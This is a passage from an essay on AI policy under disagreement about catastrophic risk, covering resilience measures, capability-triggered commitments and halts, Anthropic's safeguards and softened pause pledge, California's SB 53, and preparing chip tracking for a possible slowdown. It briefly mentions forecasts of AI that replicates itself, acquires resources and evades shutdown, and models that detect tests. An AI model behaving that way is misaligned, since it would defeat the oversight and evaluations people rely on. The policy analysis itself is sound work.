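Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject using probabilities of extinction to justify restrictions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they instead recommend resilience, meaning that society prepares to withstand and recover from harms it can't predict. Their proposals include early-warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers, and help for defenders who use AI to find software weaknesses before attackers do. They oppose limiting powerful models to a few trusted companies, partly because everyone would then depend on those companies' safeguards.

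SB 53 already requires incident reports and protects some whistleblowers, so sceptics and worried experts agree more about policy than about probabilities. But resilience measures like these work best against harms that people survive and learn from. Someone who expects the first serious failure to be fatal will support them but consider them inadequate.

#### Commitments that depend on a capability

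Developers can also commit now to adopting safeguards, or to halting, if their models reach a specified capability. Disagreement can make such a promise easier to agree on. In the adversarial collaboration, the median sceptic gave a 1% chance that evaluators would find by 2030 that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown, while the median concerned participant gave 25%. If a halt in response to that finding meant a loss of 12 units, the sceptic would expect to lose 0.12 units on average by agreeing to the promise, and the concerned participant would expect a 25% chance of getting the halt she wants.

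Once the condition is met, many of the sceptics would probably regret the promise, because by their own forecasts their median estimate of catastrophe would rise only to 1%. The promise therefore has to bind people who no longer think it is a good idea. Developers also need to notice that a model has reached the threshold, which is harder if models can detect tests.

Companies have carried out some commitments of this kind. Bommasani and colleagues report that Anthropic added stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. Nobody had to prove first that the model was dangerous.

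A promise to stop altogether has proved less durable. In February 2026, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic may have been right that stopping while its rivals continued would achieve little, but its commitment therefore depended on their actions as well as on the capabilities of its own models.

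The law gives voluntary commitments limited support. Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer for breaking its own safety plan. But the developer may change the plan if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

#### Preparing to slow down later

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter with no legal force, asks for the means to slow AI development later. This request should appeal to some people who oppose a slowdown today, because it would keep open the option of slowing down once more is known. In the fourth AI Impacts survey, researchers split almost evenly between wanting faster, slower and unchanged progress, so a proposal that doesn't require them to agree on today's pace may have wider support.

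Scher and colleagues' draft treaty suggests that a ban would require governments to know where the most powerful chips are, track new ones as factories produce them, and check whether people are using them to train stronger models. Governments could develop much of these capabilities before deciding on a ban, and it would be very hard to improvise them in an emergency.

Preparation has its own dangers. Scher and colleagues concede that inspections could leak sensitive information and that parts of their proposed agreement could help authoritarian governments. A sceptic might also fear that officials with the power to slow AI down would use it on weak evidence. Governments could reduce that fear by agreeing in advance on what evidence would justify a slowdown. Otherwise they would have to argue about it just when they needed to act.
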